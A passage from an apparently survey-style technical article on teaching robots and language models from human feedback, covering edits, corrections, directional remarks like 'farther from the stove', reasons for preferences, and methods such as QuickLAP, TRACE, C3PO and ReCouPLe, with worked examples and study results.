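| Preferring the edited text to the draft (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
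| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, the model learned almost nothing about summaries from imitating the light editor. DPO did better than imitation with light edits, but with thorough edits to summaries it left the model worse than before training. Some DPO models tended to repeat the same text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers cut off these repetitions before measuring the results. Combining both methods in one training run gave by far the best summaries, but not the best emails.

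The last row describes a system that keeps all the trained models and gradually favours whichever one the current user edits least. It was never the best but never far behind, which is useful for a company that does not know how thoroughly its users edit. The results were similar when a different language model played the user in the final test. Misra and colleagues did not run the version that learns from the amount of editing, and they leave tests with people to future work.

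Human edits have proved useful for judging writing in general. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), professional writers edited paragraphs by three language models to improve them and rated their quality out of 10. Paragraphs rated 2 received about ten edits on average, and those rated 10 received between two and three. Higher-rated paragraphs had fewer clichés and awkward phrases, but writers removed unnecessary explanation from them about as often as from lower-rated ones. The number of edits therefore measures some kinds of fault better than others.

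Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 of these before-and-after pairs, treating the edited version as better. The best model matched 74% of the judgements in a set of 4,729 comparisons, on which leading language models of the time did little better than chance. When nine experienced writers compared new texts, their choices matched the reward model's 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its scores for the two texts were far apart. But the model was trained on what professional writers tend to prefer, so its scores would be a poor guide for someone who likes ornate prose.

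### Impossible, mistaken and tangled alternatives

Coactive learning assumes that the system could have produced the foil. If a person keeps asking for something impossible, the updates can badly distort the learned weights. Suppose the arm has learned the weights (0.8, 0.4) and performs B, with features (0.6, 0.5). Its owner says it should have kept farther away, on a route with features (1.0, 0.5), which is beyond its reach. Each remark adds 0.4 to the weight on distance. Because the arm can't comply, the owner repeats the remark, and after ten remarks the weights are (4.8, 0.4). The arm now weights distance 12 times as heavily as speed, though the owner values it only twice as much. On its next task, the arm may move slowly along a needlessly wide path.

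The robot can detect this problem because it always performs the highest-scoring trajectory it can find. If the foil already scores higher than that trajectory under the robot's own weights, the robot either cannot carry out the foil or failed to find it. The weights don't need to change in either case. The robot should check whether the foil is possible and, if it isn't, tell the owner.

An assistant may likewise be unable to anticipate an edit. A user who changes a meeting from Monday to Tuesday may know something that the assistant did not, and probably has no general preference for Tuesdays. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that drafts plans and emails for contacting people, instructs a language model to learn from changes to an email's style, such as replacing "Best regards," with "Thanks,", and to ignore changes to content, such as dates. It also records the situation, since the user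 may sign off this way only in a first message to a particular person.

A foil is mistaken if the person would not actually prefer it to what the agent did. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that their guarantee still holds on average if foils are improvements on average, so occasional mistakes need not prevent learning. This does not help if a person makes the same mistake every time. For example, an owner who watches through a badly placed camera may always underestimate the gap between the arm and the stove, and the arm will learn to stay too far away. A robot that can predict a foil's outcome could show the owner that outcome before learning from the foil. The owner might then see that going round the table would also have knocked over the cup.

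The most common problem may be that the foil differs from the fact in several ways at once. If the arm starts with both weights at zero, one correction from A to B changes them to (0.4, −0.3). The arm now picks B, but the negative weight on speed also makes it choose the slower of two routes equally far from the stove. The owner likes speed and only accepted a slower route to avoid the stove. A later correction can repair this if the owner notices the new fault. For example, if the arm has just performed B and the owner points out a route with features (0.6, 0.9), the weights become (0.4, 0.1), and the arm favors speed.

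*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses words to limit what a correction changes. In one example, a partly self-driving car approaches roadworks and the driver pushes the steering wheel. The push moves the car away from the traffic cones, but it may also change the car's lane and its distance from a puddle. Without words, the system updates the weights of all these features together, much as coactive learning would. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", one language model marks which features the remark is about, and another estimates how much their weights should change and how certain that estimate is. The weights of the unmarked features then barely change. A vague remark such as "Stay away!" leaves both the cones and the puddle marked, with low confidence, so the system relies more on the push.

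QuickLAP also assumes that people avoid large corrections because making them takes effort, so it does not treat a small push as proof that the driver wanted only a small change. In simulated driving and robot tasks, it reduced the error in the learned weights by more than 70% compared with learning from pushes alone. Participants in two user studies found it easier to understand and preferred the behaviour it learned.

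A correction can't single out a feature that the system doesn't measure. Suppose the owner recommends a route because the arm makes less noise on it, but the two routes match in distance and speed. The update is then zero, however often the owner repeats the correction. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) addresses this by also letting users say what is wrong with a proposal, so that the system can add the missing feature.

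## Learning from a direction: "faster", "farther from the stove"

"Farther from the stove" gives the robot only a direction, not a named alternative, so the robot has to work out what a better attempt would look like.

Image search used directional feedback before robotics did. In 2012 Adriana Kovashka, Devi Parikh and Kristen Grauman presented WhittleSearch, which let a shopper pick a picture of a shoe and ask for one like it but more formal. The program had already learned to score pictures on attributes such as formality, using pairs that people had ranked. It favoured shoes that scored higher than the chosen one, and each further remark narrowed the search. A shop has a fixed catalogue and attributes its designers can list in advance, whereas a robot arm can move in countless ways and may also have to learn what words like "farther" refer to.

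### One space for trajectories and sentences

Yang and colleagues turn trajectories and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space. A neural network computes each trajectory's vector from camera images and the arm's own position readings, and T5, a pretrained language model, computes each sentence's vector. They want the vector for "farther from the stove" to point from any trajectory towards others that stay farther away from the stove.

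The networks learn this from pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. If φ<sub>A</sub> and φ<sub>B</sub> are the trajectories' vectors and ψ is the sentence's vector, the alignment loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\log \sigma\big(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is small when the sentence's vector points the same way as the change from A to B.

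In a simplified version of the spoon example, the shared space has two dimensions, distance and speed. A is (0.2, 0.8), B is (0.6, 0.5), "farther" is (1, 0) and "faster" is (0, 1). The change from A to B is (0.4, −0.3). Its dot product with "farther" is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.51. "Faster" describes the change falsely and has a loss of 0.85. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the losses for true descriptions. A real shared space has more dimensions, and they aren't labeled.

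The networks could also reduce the loss by lengthening all the vectors without improving their directions. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the length of trajectory vectors to at most about 1 and the length of sentence vectors close to 1.

The simplest use of the shared space is to improve one trajectory at a time. The user watches an attempt and comments, and the program searches a fixed set of trajectories for one that differs from the attempt in the direction of the comment. The program doesn't store earlier comments, so it may respond to "farther" with a slow trajectory and then to "faster" with one close to the stove again.

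The formula for this search may also cause problems. Yang and colleagues describe it as a cosine similarity between the sentence and the change in the trajectory, but the printed version divides by the lengths of the two trajectories' vectors instead of the length of the change. Suppose the user responds to A with "farther", and the program can choose (0.6, 0.8), which is farther away at the same speed, or (0.6, 0.3), which is equally far but much slower. Cosine similarity favours the first, but the printed formula favours the second because its vector is shorter, so the user would get a slower trajectory without asking for one.

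### From a sentence to a preference

To learn a reward function, the program needs to remember what the user has said. Yang and colleagues convert each remark into comparisons that the Bradley–Terry model can handle. They add the sentence's vector to the trajectory's vector and treat the result as an imagined, improved trajectory. For "farther" after A, this is

$$(0.2, 0.8) + (1, 0) = (1.2, 0.8)$$

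The program needs only this trajectory's vector, because the reward function takes vectors as input. The arm therefore doesn't have to be able to perform the trajectory, and here it couldn't, since distance only goes up to 1.

The explicit loss assumes that the user prefers the improved trajectory to the original. With the owner's weights of 2 for distance and 1 for speed, the original is worth 1.2 and the improved trajectory 3.2. The difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that the owner prefers the improved trajectory.

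The implicit loss uses the fact that the user could have said something else. If they asked for more distance, more distance was probably a bigger improvement than more speed. The program constructs the trajectories that other sentences would have led to and assumes that the user prefers the one they asked for. "Faster" would have led to (0.2, 1.8), worth 2.2. The requested trajectory is worth 1 point more, so the predicted probability that the user prefers it is 0.73.

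Each loss is minus the logarithm of the corresponding probability, and training minimises the sum of the losses. The program averages the implicit loss over several sentences drawn at random from a collection. The table shows why the choice of sentences matters. It gives the probability, under three possible sets of weights, that the trajectory for "farther" beats each alternative.

| Weights (distance, speed) | Beats the original | Beats "faster" | Beats "slower" |
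|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| (1, 2) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| (2, −1) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The explicit loss shows that distance is good but provides only weak evidence against the weights (1, 2), under which speed matters more. The comparison with "faster" makes those weights much less likely. But on its own it also favours (2, −1), as if the owner disliked speed. Including "slower" removes this bias, so the program has no reason to prefer (2, 1) to (2, −1). This is right, because someone who asks for more distance hasn't revealed whether they like speed.

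### Choosing what to show next

A remark is most useful when the robot could not have predicted it. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, extended the method so that the robot chooses which trajectory to show. It picks the one with the highest mutual information between the user's remark and their reward weights *w*:

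$$I = H(\text{remark}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{remark} \mid w)\big]$$

*H* is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's weights. The answer should be hard for the robot to predict but easy for the user to give, as when Bıyık and colleagues chose pairs.

Suppose the robot thinks its user cares about either distance or speed, with equal probability, and will say either "farther" or "faster".

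| Trajectory shown | Chance of "farther" if the user cares about distance | Chance of "farther" if the user cares about speed | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close and slow | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Close and fairly fast | 90% | 70% | 0.05 |
| Nearly right for both users | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The robot should show the close, slow trajectory. A remark about the nearly perfect one would be just as hard to predict, but only because either user would comment more or less at random.

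To calculate these chances, Hirota and colleagues assume that a user is more likely to say a sentence that better matches the difference between their ideal trajectory and the one shown. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the trajectory's features, possibly plus a constant, and that the weight vector and the feature vector each have a length of about 1. The ideal trajectory's feature vector then equals the weight vector, so the program doesn't have to search for it.

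The assumption about length can produce odd predictions. Scaled to length 1, the owner's weights are (0.89, 0.45) and trajectory A is (0.24, 0.97). To get from A to the ideal, the arm has to move farther away and slow down. The model therefore predicts that this owner will sometimes say "slower", even though they like speed. This makes sense if a wider path takes more time, but not if the arm could move farther away without slowing down.

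The robot uses these assumptions only to choose what to show. Once it has collected the remarks, it trains a neural network on them with the explicit and implicit losses, so the final reward function doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

### Evidence from simulations and users

Yang and colleagues first tested the shared space with two simulated robot arms, one that lifted a cube and one that pushed a button. They wrote short sentences for a few features, such as height and speed, and used GPT-3.5 to expand them to more than 600 sentences for each task. On trajectories and sentences not used in training, the sentence's vector pointed the right way 84.9% of the time for the cube and 82.9% for the button, compared with 50% for guessing. When they left T5 unchanged and trained only the network for trajectories, the scores were 76.3% and 73.4%. Even the better version got about one sentence in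 six wrong, and such an error during teaching could make the robot learn the opposite of what its user wants.

Simulated users improved trajectories step by step, but the trajectories never reached the best possible reward. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the program's lack of memory. Learning a reward function worked better, and it took fewer questions with comparative statements than with pairwise choices. Using both losses also worked better than using either alone.

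Hirota and colleagues found that actively selecting the trajectories sped up learning further. In their simulations, the program that learned from pairwise choices got better at predicting preferences between typical trajectories but worse at finding the best one. Active selection had only a small advantage over two other ways of selecting informative trajectories, which trained several reward models and looked for disagreement between them. These results depend on simulated users whose rewards really were weighted sums of the features that the sentences described.

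Ten people then tried the method with a real robot arm on the spoon task. In the first study, they commented on one trajectory after another until they were satisfied or had made ten comments. Some were satisfied quickly and others took much longer, perhaps because the robot had only 32 trajectories, which didn't include the ones they wanted.

In the second study, the same people taught the robot twice, once with 20 comparative statements and once with 20 pairwise choices. Half of them started with each method. They scored the language method 23.9% higher on average, and each answer took 11.3% less time, including typing. The table shows how many of the ten found each method satisfactory in three respects.

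| Respect | Comparative statements | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Saves time | 9 | 1 |
| Adapts to the user | 8 | 3 |
| Convenient | 6 | 8 |

More people found pairwise choices convenient, which fits the evidence that putting feedback into words takes effort. Language feedback also saved only a little time, even though people watched one trajectory per answer instead of two. Thinking of a comment and typing it must have taken much of the time they saved by watching one fewer. Response times also varied more between trajectories with language feedback.

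After every five answers, people rated the trajectory that was best according to what the robot had learned. These ratings were significantly higher with language over the whole session, but they fell between the fifth and tenth comments. Yang and colleagues suggest that the average after five comments may have been too high by chance, since the group was small and opinions varied widely. People may also have been more lenient early on, when they had watched the robot only five times.

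The comparison favoured language in two ways. Everyone had already practised giving comments in the first study, which Hirota and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the second. The robot also chose the pairs at random, although carefully chosen pairs are known to be easier to choose between and more informative. The study therefore shows only that comments beat randomly chosen pairs.

A third study, with another group of ten people, compared active and random selection of the trajectories people commented on. Active selection raised people's scores by 8.31% on average. With so few people, this is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be for other users.

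The robot can learn only from comments on things that appeared in its training data. In the spoon task, the training sentences covered speed, distance from the pan and success at picking up the spoon, so the robot could not reliably interpret "keep away from the kettle". *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) instead uses verbal corrections to specify which features the robot should consider and demonstrations to learn how much they matter.

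### Where the losses can mislead

Working through the equations with the spoon example exposes several problems that the experiments did not isolate.

The first concerns the size of the change. Because every sentence vector has a length of about 1, "a touch faster" and "much faster" move the imagined trajectory by about the same amount. Suppose a user wants a speed of 0.55 and the arm moves at 0.3. They say "faster", and the program imagines a speed of 1.3. The original was 0.25 too slow, but the imagined trajectory is 0.75 too fast. The program records that the user prefers 1.3 to 0.3, when they would actually prefer 0.3. If being too fast is as bad as being too slow, the imagined trajectory is an improvement only when

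$$\text{step} < 2 \times \text{gap}$$

where the gap is the difference between the current speed and the ideal one. Distances in a learned space differ from those in this example, but the problem remains. If trajectory vectors have a maximum length of 1, no two trajectories can be more than 2 apart, so a step of 1 is half the largest possible change.

This gets worse when the user prefers a middle speed, saying "faster" at 0.3 and "slower" at 0.8. If the reward function is linear in speed, the two remarks push its weight in opposite directions, and the robot may learn that speed doesn't matter. A neural network can represent a peak at 0.55, but the program would train it on the claims that 1.3 is better than 0.3 and that −0.2 is better than 0.8. Both claims are false for this user, and a function that rewards extreme speeds would fit them. With a step of 0.2 instead of 1, the program would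 learn that 0.5 is better than 0.3 and 0.6 is better than 0.8, which are both true. The robot could choose a smaller step when someone says "a bit", or try a moderate change and ask whether it was enough.

The implicit loss can also produce the wrong weights when the user is already satisfied with one feature. Suppose the arm stays as far from the stove as its owner wants but moves slowly. The owner says "faster" because more distance would gain them nothing, but the update treats the remark as evidence that speed matters more than distance. If the program starts with the correct weights of 2 for distance and 1 for speed, compares "faster" only with "farther", and uses a step size of 0.5, two such remarks change the weights to about 1.4 and 1.9. The arm may then start moving close to the stove again.

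This problem should get worse as the robot improves, because the robot will fix the most important faults first and then hear mostly about lesser ones. Yang and colleagues showed random trajectories, which partly hides the problem because many of those trajectories still have the important faults. Hirota and colleagues' model of what users say would predict the owner's remark correctly, because it considers how far the trajectory is from the ideal. But they use that model to select trajectories and still train the final reward function with the implicit loss.

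The losses also don't account for why the user wants a change. For example, a user may want the arm farther from the stove only while the stove is hot. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) criticises existing methods for not using the reasons behind what people say.

### Adding a push to the words

A person standing next to a robot can show how far to move as well as say in which direction. In QuickLAP, where a remark limits what a push changes, Abi Nader and colleagues adjust each reward weight by

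$$\Delta w = \frac{v\,\Delta\phi + \mu}{p\,v + 1}$$

Δφ is how much the push changed the feature, and μ is a language model's estimate of how much the weight should change, given the remark. The uncertainty of that estimate is *v*. The smaller *v* is, the closer the weight change is to μ and the less the push affects it. *p* is how strongly the update favors the old weight. It is small for features that the remark is about and large for the rest, so the weights of the rest hardly change.

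Suppose the owner pushes the arm from trajectory A towards B, which increases the distance by 0.4 and reduces the speed by 0.3. The table uses *p* = 1 for features that the remark may be about and 100 for others. For the clear remark, the language model's suggested change is to raise the weight on distance by 1, with *v* = 0.1, and it gives no useful estimate for speed (*v* = 10). For the vague remark, the suggested changes are an increase of 0.3 in the weight on distance and no change to the weight on speed, with *v* = 2 for both.

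| What the owner does | Change in the weight on distance | Change in the weight on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes silently | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| Pushes and says "Careful!" | +0.37 | −0.20 |
| Pushes and says "Farther from the stove!" | +0.95 | 0.00 |

After a push with no remark, the robot wrongly concludes that its owner dislikes speed. The clear remark prevents this mistake, and even the vague one reduces it.

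In a simulated arm task, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP. This 56% reduction is smaller than the overall reduction of more than 70% that the paper claims, so that figure doesn't hold for every task. Using the remark only to decide which weights the push could change barely reduced the error, to 0.100. Most of the improvement came from the language model's estimates of how the weights should change. A version that used these estimates but left the push out of the update did just as well, although its language model still received a description of what the push had changed.

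The push mattered more with ordinary users. After a pilot with 12 experts, Abi Nader and colleagues had 15 other people correct a simulated car by speaking and turning a steering wheel. QuickLAP learned more accurately than both the version that left pushes out of its update and the version that didn't use words. People often gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which didn't match any one feature, and the system then relied more on the steering. When one person said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, QuickLAP avoided the large mistake it would have made by learning from the push alone.

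Participants did not find QuickLAP significantly easier to use or more predictable than pushes alone. The researchers had also shown them which behaviour to teach, so the study tested whether people could convey a given preference, not whether the system could discover the preferences they already had.

### Testing an interpretation before relying on it

QuickLAP makes a smaller change when a remark's meaning is uncertain. An agent could instead test its interpretation first. In the film recommendation task, Li and colleagues treat what the user wants as a set of fixed requirements, such as a genre and a decade. A direction can sometimes be treated as a fixed requirement too. Someone who asks for a hotel cheaper than one at €100 rules out every hotel at that price or above.

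Li and colleagues' algorithm, TRACE, arranges possible sets of requirements in a tree, where each branch adds one requirement. When the user complains, TRACE guesses which requirement the complaint refers to. It then recommends films that meet both this requirement and the ones it has already accepted. If the user's response contradicts any of these requirements, TRACE drops the new one. If several rounds pass without a contradiction, it accepts the new requirement and looks for the next.

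Suppose the program wrongly guesses that the user wants films from the 1980s, and each list of such films has a 50% chance of drawing a complaint about the decade. The chance that the mistake goes undetected falls from 50% after one round to 3% after five. More rounds make mistakes rarer but take more of the user's time. When the program could show at most 20 lists, three rounds per requirement worked better than five, producing an acceptable final list in 78% of runs instead of 73%. With a limit of 60 lists and five rounds per requirement, it succeeded in 86%. Methods that prompted a small language model with the same feedback succeeded in at most 42% of runs with 20 lists and 48% with 60.

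Testing helps most when the program misreads feedback. Li and colleagues replaced some of the extracted requirements with wrong ones and compared TRACE with programs that accepted every requirement immediately. These runs used TRACE's larger default budget.

| Share of requirements replaced | Success with testing | Best success without testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
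| 50% | 60% | 8% |

The tests used simulated users, which keep responding however many lists they are shown. TRACE also depends on recognising contradictions reliably, and it treats a response that contradicts nothing as a pass. A real user who stops commenting could therefore lead TRACE to accept a wrong requirement. The method suits firm requirements better than trade-offs, such as wanting a cheap hotel but being happy to pay a little more for a quiet room.

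Identifying the requirements isn't always enough to meet them. In a travel planning task, TRACE identified every requirement in 84% of cases with a small language model and 86% with a larger one. The small model then produced a valid plan in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for the larger one.

### How widely a remark applies

Someone who tells a chatbot "shorter" after reading a draft email may mean this email, all work emails or everything it writes. A system that learns from the remark has to decide how widely to apply it. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem of applying feedback too widely, which it calls overgeneralisation. In its example, a user doesn't want emojis in emails to their boss, and the system stops using them in other messages too.

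Their method, C3PO, turns one piece of feedback into training data. GPT-4 lists the kinds of request the feedback might apply to and writes examples. It also writes requests that look similar but that the feedback should not affect. For instance, if the user wants only code in reply to Python questions, a request to compare the popularity of Python and Julia still needs an ordinary answer. The data also includes a fixed set of unrelated requests.

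The model being trained answers all of these requests as it normally would. It then revises its answers to the relevant ones to follow the feedback. Training combines two goals:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{relevant}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{imitate}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{imitate}}(\text{similar})$$

The first part uses DPO to make the model prefer its revised answers to its original ones. The other parts, weighted by the two λs, make it imitate its original answers wherever the feedback doesn't apply.

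Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, a small language model, with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of these, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. The first score in the table measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much its behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply, and should be close to 0.

| How the model received the feedback | Improvement where it applies | Change where it doesn't |
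|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| In the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitating the revised answers, and the original ones elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on relevant requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The model followed the feedback best when the feedback was in the prompt, but many answers that should have stayed the same also changed. DPO without the two imitation terms changed behaviour more where the feedback didn't apply than where it did. With C3PO, the model followed the feedback somewhat less well, but there were far fewer unwanted changes. Preserving the original behaviour more strictly, by matching the probability of every possible next word, made the model follow the feedback much less well.

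Stephan and colleagues also trained the model on two pieces of feedback separately and added the resulting changes together. Across ten such pairs, the combined model followed each piece of feedback almost as well as the model trained on that piece alone. This might let a user add preferences one at a time, though tests on pairs can't show whether it would work with dozens of preferences.

GPT-4 wrote the training requests and did most of the scoring, so the results depend heavily on its judgement of where feedback applies. Mistral-7B is also an old model, and newer ones may be better at applying a prompt selectively. Remarks like "shorter" are probably the hardest cases, because the speaker doesn't say where they apply, unlike someone who asks for no emojis in emails to their boss. GPT-4 would have to guess which requests are relevant, and C3PO would then train the model to follow that guess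 consistently.

Later methods keep more of what the user said. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes training models directly on remarks instead of converting them into scores, which discard most of the detail. A remark such as "accurate, but too long" can teach the model about both accuracy and length. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow even mistaken ones. If a user asks for a shorter summary of a contract and wrongly calls the cancellation terms irrelevant, such a model might leave them out without objecting.

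## Learning from a reason: "this one, because..."

In an example from *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, a robot arm learns to pick up a box big enough for storing toys. In every pair of attempts its owner sees, the arm picks up a large red box in one and a small blue box in the other, and the owner prefers the large red one. A program that learns only from these choices may learn to favor red boxes. A preference for red would explain every choice so far, so the mistake would show only when the arm had to choose between a large blue box and a small red one. If the owner adds "because it's bigger", the reason identifies which difference between the chosen and rejected boxes mattered.

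### When a learner credits the wrong feature

Researchers call it causal confusion when a program relies on something that merely accompanies what the person wants. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lies to the right. An agent may learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that a system can learn the wrong reward even with plenty of data. The researchers trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 pairwise choices from a simulated teacher, then used those functions to train agents.

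| Task | Choices predicted correctly on new pairs | Success with the learned reward function | Success with the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot's reward function used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. In most training attempts the spoon approached from the front, where the signed difference and the distance shrink together. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference turns negative and keeps falling, so moving the spoon behind the person's head scored higher than feeding them. More practice would not have helped, because all three learned reward functions scored the bad behaviour higher than the good.

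Removing measurements irrelevant to the task, such as the angles of the arm's joints, made the reaching arm much better, but a designer has to know which ones to remove. A reason lets the person who has the preference supply that knowledge. A reason might not have been enough for the feeding robot, since "because the spoon is closer" fits both the signed difference and the distance in most of the training attempts.

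### Choosing a reason from a list

The easiest way to give a reason is to pick one from a list. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a self-driving car to handle the same situation and asked which they preferred. They then asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. The seven features included the car's speed and its distance from other cars.

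The program treats the answer as evidence about the person's weights, much as it treats a choice. It assumes that a person names feature *f* with probability

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_f |\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\, w_i |\Delta_i|}}$$

where *w<sub>f</sub>* is the weight on the feature and Δ*<sub>f</sub>* is how much the two trajectories differ in it. β describes how reliably people name the feature that made the biggest difference.

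Suppose the spoon arm performs trajectory C, which is close to the stove and slow (0.2, 0.5), and trajectory D, which is farther away and faster (0.6, 0.9). Because D is better by 0.4 on both features, an owner with weights of 2 for distance and 1 for speed picks it with probability 0.77, and so does an owner with the reverse weights. The robot therefore can't infer from the choice which owner it has. If the owner then says that distance counted most, the probability the robot assigns to the weights (2, 1) rises from 50% to 73%, given a β of 2.5, as Basu and colleagues assumed.

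A reason helps most when, as here, several differences favour the same option. Between the earlier trajectories A and B, only distance favours B, so "because it's farther from the stove" adds little information beyond the choice. The formula also assumes that more of every feature is better. If someone hates speed, its weight is negative, and the formula assigns a low probability to their naming speed, however much it mattered.

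In simulations with up to 40 questions, the program found the true weights faster when it asked for reasons as well as choices. Reasons still helped when they were less reliable than the program assumed. If the simulated users named features at random, the program did about as well as with choices alone. Letting users say "I don't know" also helped. In one test, the probability the program assigned to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the program tried to predict who would say "I don't know" and chose its questions accordingly, that probability fell to 0.23.

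Ten students then taught the car their own driving style, with 20 questions of each kind. On new roads, 74% of the time they preferred the car that had asked for reasons. But that car had received two answers per question, so the comparison doesn't show that reasons are more useful than extra choices. In a pilot study, people also chose more consistently when they had to give reasons. This may be because the program picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

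### Marking the moments that mattered

In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), people choose between two short clips and then mark the time steps that mattered to their decision. They don't have to name a feature, so they don't need to understand the robot's sensors. The program finds the steps its reward function is most sensitive to by calculating how much the predicted reward would change if the inputs at each step changed slightly. Training then penalises any mismatch between these steps and the marked ones. A further penalty favours reward functions that depend on only a few steps, because people usually mark only a few.

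Karalus tested this on three simulated bodies that learn to walk, run or hop, with 700 choices for each. The marks clearly sped up learning only for the hopping body. For the other two, the average was higher, but the difference could be due to chance. Agents that learned without marks eventually caught up in all three tasks. The marks still helped in several tests with simulated teachers that made mistakes.

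A program also made the marks, using a similar sensitivity analysis of an agent that had already learned the task. Such marks may be easier for a reward network to match than a person's. People may also find marking hard work, as they did in Koppol and colleagues' study.

Marking would not solve the problem with the boxes. The large box is red at every step, so no selection of steps can separate its size from its colour.

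### Learning from the features people leave out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask about each feature separately. A person comparing two mushrooms says which one they prefer overall, then which colour they prefer, which shape, and so on. The program fits its reward function to all these answers.

The person also says which features mattered, and the program assumes that the others did not. It can then create new training pairs without asking the person to judge them. If the owner of the robot arm prefers the large red box to the small blue one and mentions only size, the program swaps the colours and records that the owner would also prefer a large blue box to a small red one. If there are six features and the person mentions one, the program can create up to 31 new pairs from a single answer.

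Swapping the values of unmentioned features is a fairly safe way to learn from what people leave out. People leave out features that both options share, even important ones, but swapping equal values changes nothing. The method goes wrong when people mention only the largest of several differences. Suppose three features add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 points to the chosen option's lead, and the person mentions only the first. If the program swaps the other two, the option it records as better is 0.3 points worse.

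In simulations with mushrooms, the full method needed fewer examples than learning from choices alone or using either half of the method. Its advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better than choices alone on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's written descriptions of their preferences, such as wanting few stops.

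Peng and colleagues then had 36 people answer questions about mushrooms, 12 for each type of question, and the full method again learned best. People who compared every feature took longer, were more frustrated, and found it harder to describe their preferences than people who only chose between mushrooms. Those who compared every feature and also wrote a description had more to do but reported no such problems, which may be chance with such small groups. The researchers had also told everyone which features made a mushroom valuable, so participants could take their reasons from the instructions instead of examining their own preferences.

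### Reasons in the speaker's own words

ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, accepts reasons as ordinary sentences and needs no list of features. Like Yang and colleagues' method, it maps trajectories and sentences to vectors in a shared space. The vector φ represents the trajectory, θ the task description (such as "pick up the larger cube"), and ψ the reason. The reward is the dot product φ · θ. Training changes only the network that computes φ, and the language model stays fixed.

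ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi \qquad\qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The dot product of φ<sub>∥</sub> with θ is *r*<sub>∥</sub>, the part of the reward that the reason accounts for, and the dot product of φ<sub>⊥</sub> with θ is *r*<sub>⊥</sub>, the rest. In the losses below, Δ means the preferred trajectory's value minus the other's.

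The reason loss applies the Bradley–Terry model to *r*<sub>∥</sub> alone, so that the reason has to explain the choice:

$$L_{\text{reason}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta r_{\parallel})$$

This doesn't stop the rest of the reward from favouring red boxes. ReCouPLe has two variants that deal with this. The equality variant pushes the rest of the reward to be the same for both trajectories:

$$L_{\text{eq}} = (\Delta r_{\perp})^2$$

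The inequality variant lets the rest differ, but pushes the reason to account for more of the difference. It also adds the ordinary loss for choices, which uses the total reward:

$$L_{\text{ineq}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta r_{\parallel} - \Delta r_{\perp}) - \log \sigma(\Delta r_{\parallel} + \Delta r_{\perp})$$

Finally, a ratio regulariser keeps the network from putting the whole reward in the reason's direction. It adds a penalty when *r*<sub>∥</sub> makes up more than a fraction α of the total. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

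$$L_{\text{ratio}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{|r_{\parallel}|}{|r_{\parallel}| + |r_{\perp}|} - \alpha\right)$$

This is compatible with the equality loss, because the rest of the reward can be large as long as it is the same for both trajectories.

### A box with two features

To see what the losses do, suppose the space has two dimensions and the network gives a box the vector (*a* × size, *b* × redness). Size is 1 for large and 0 for small, and redness is 1 for red and 0 for blue. The task vector is (1, 1), so the reward is *a* × size + *b* × redness, and *a* and *b* are the weights on size and colour.

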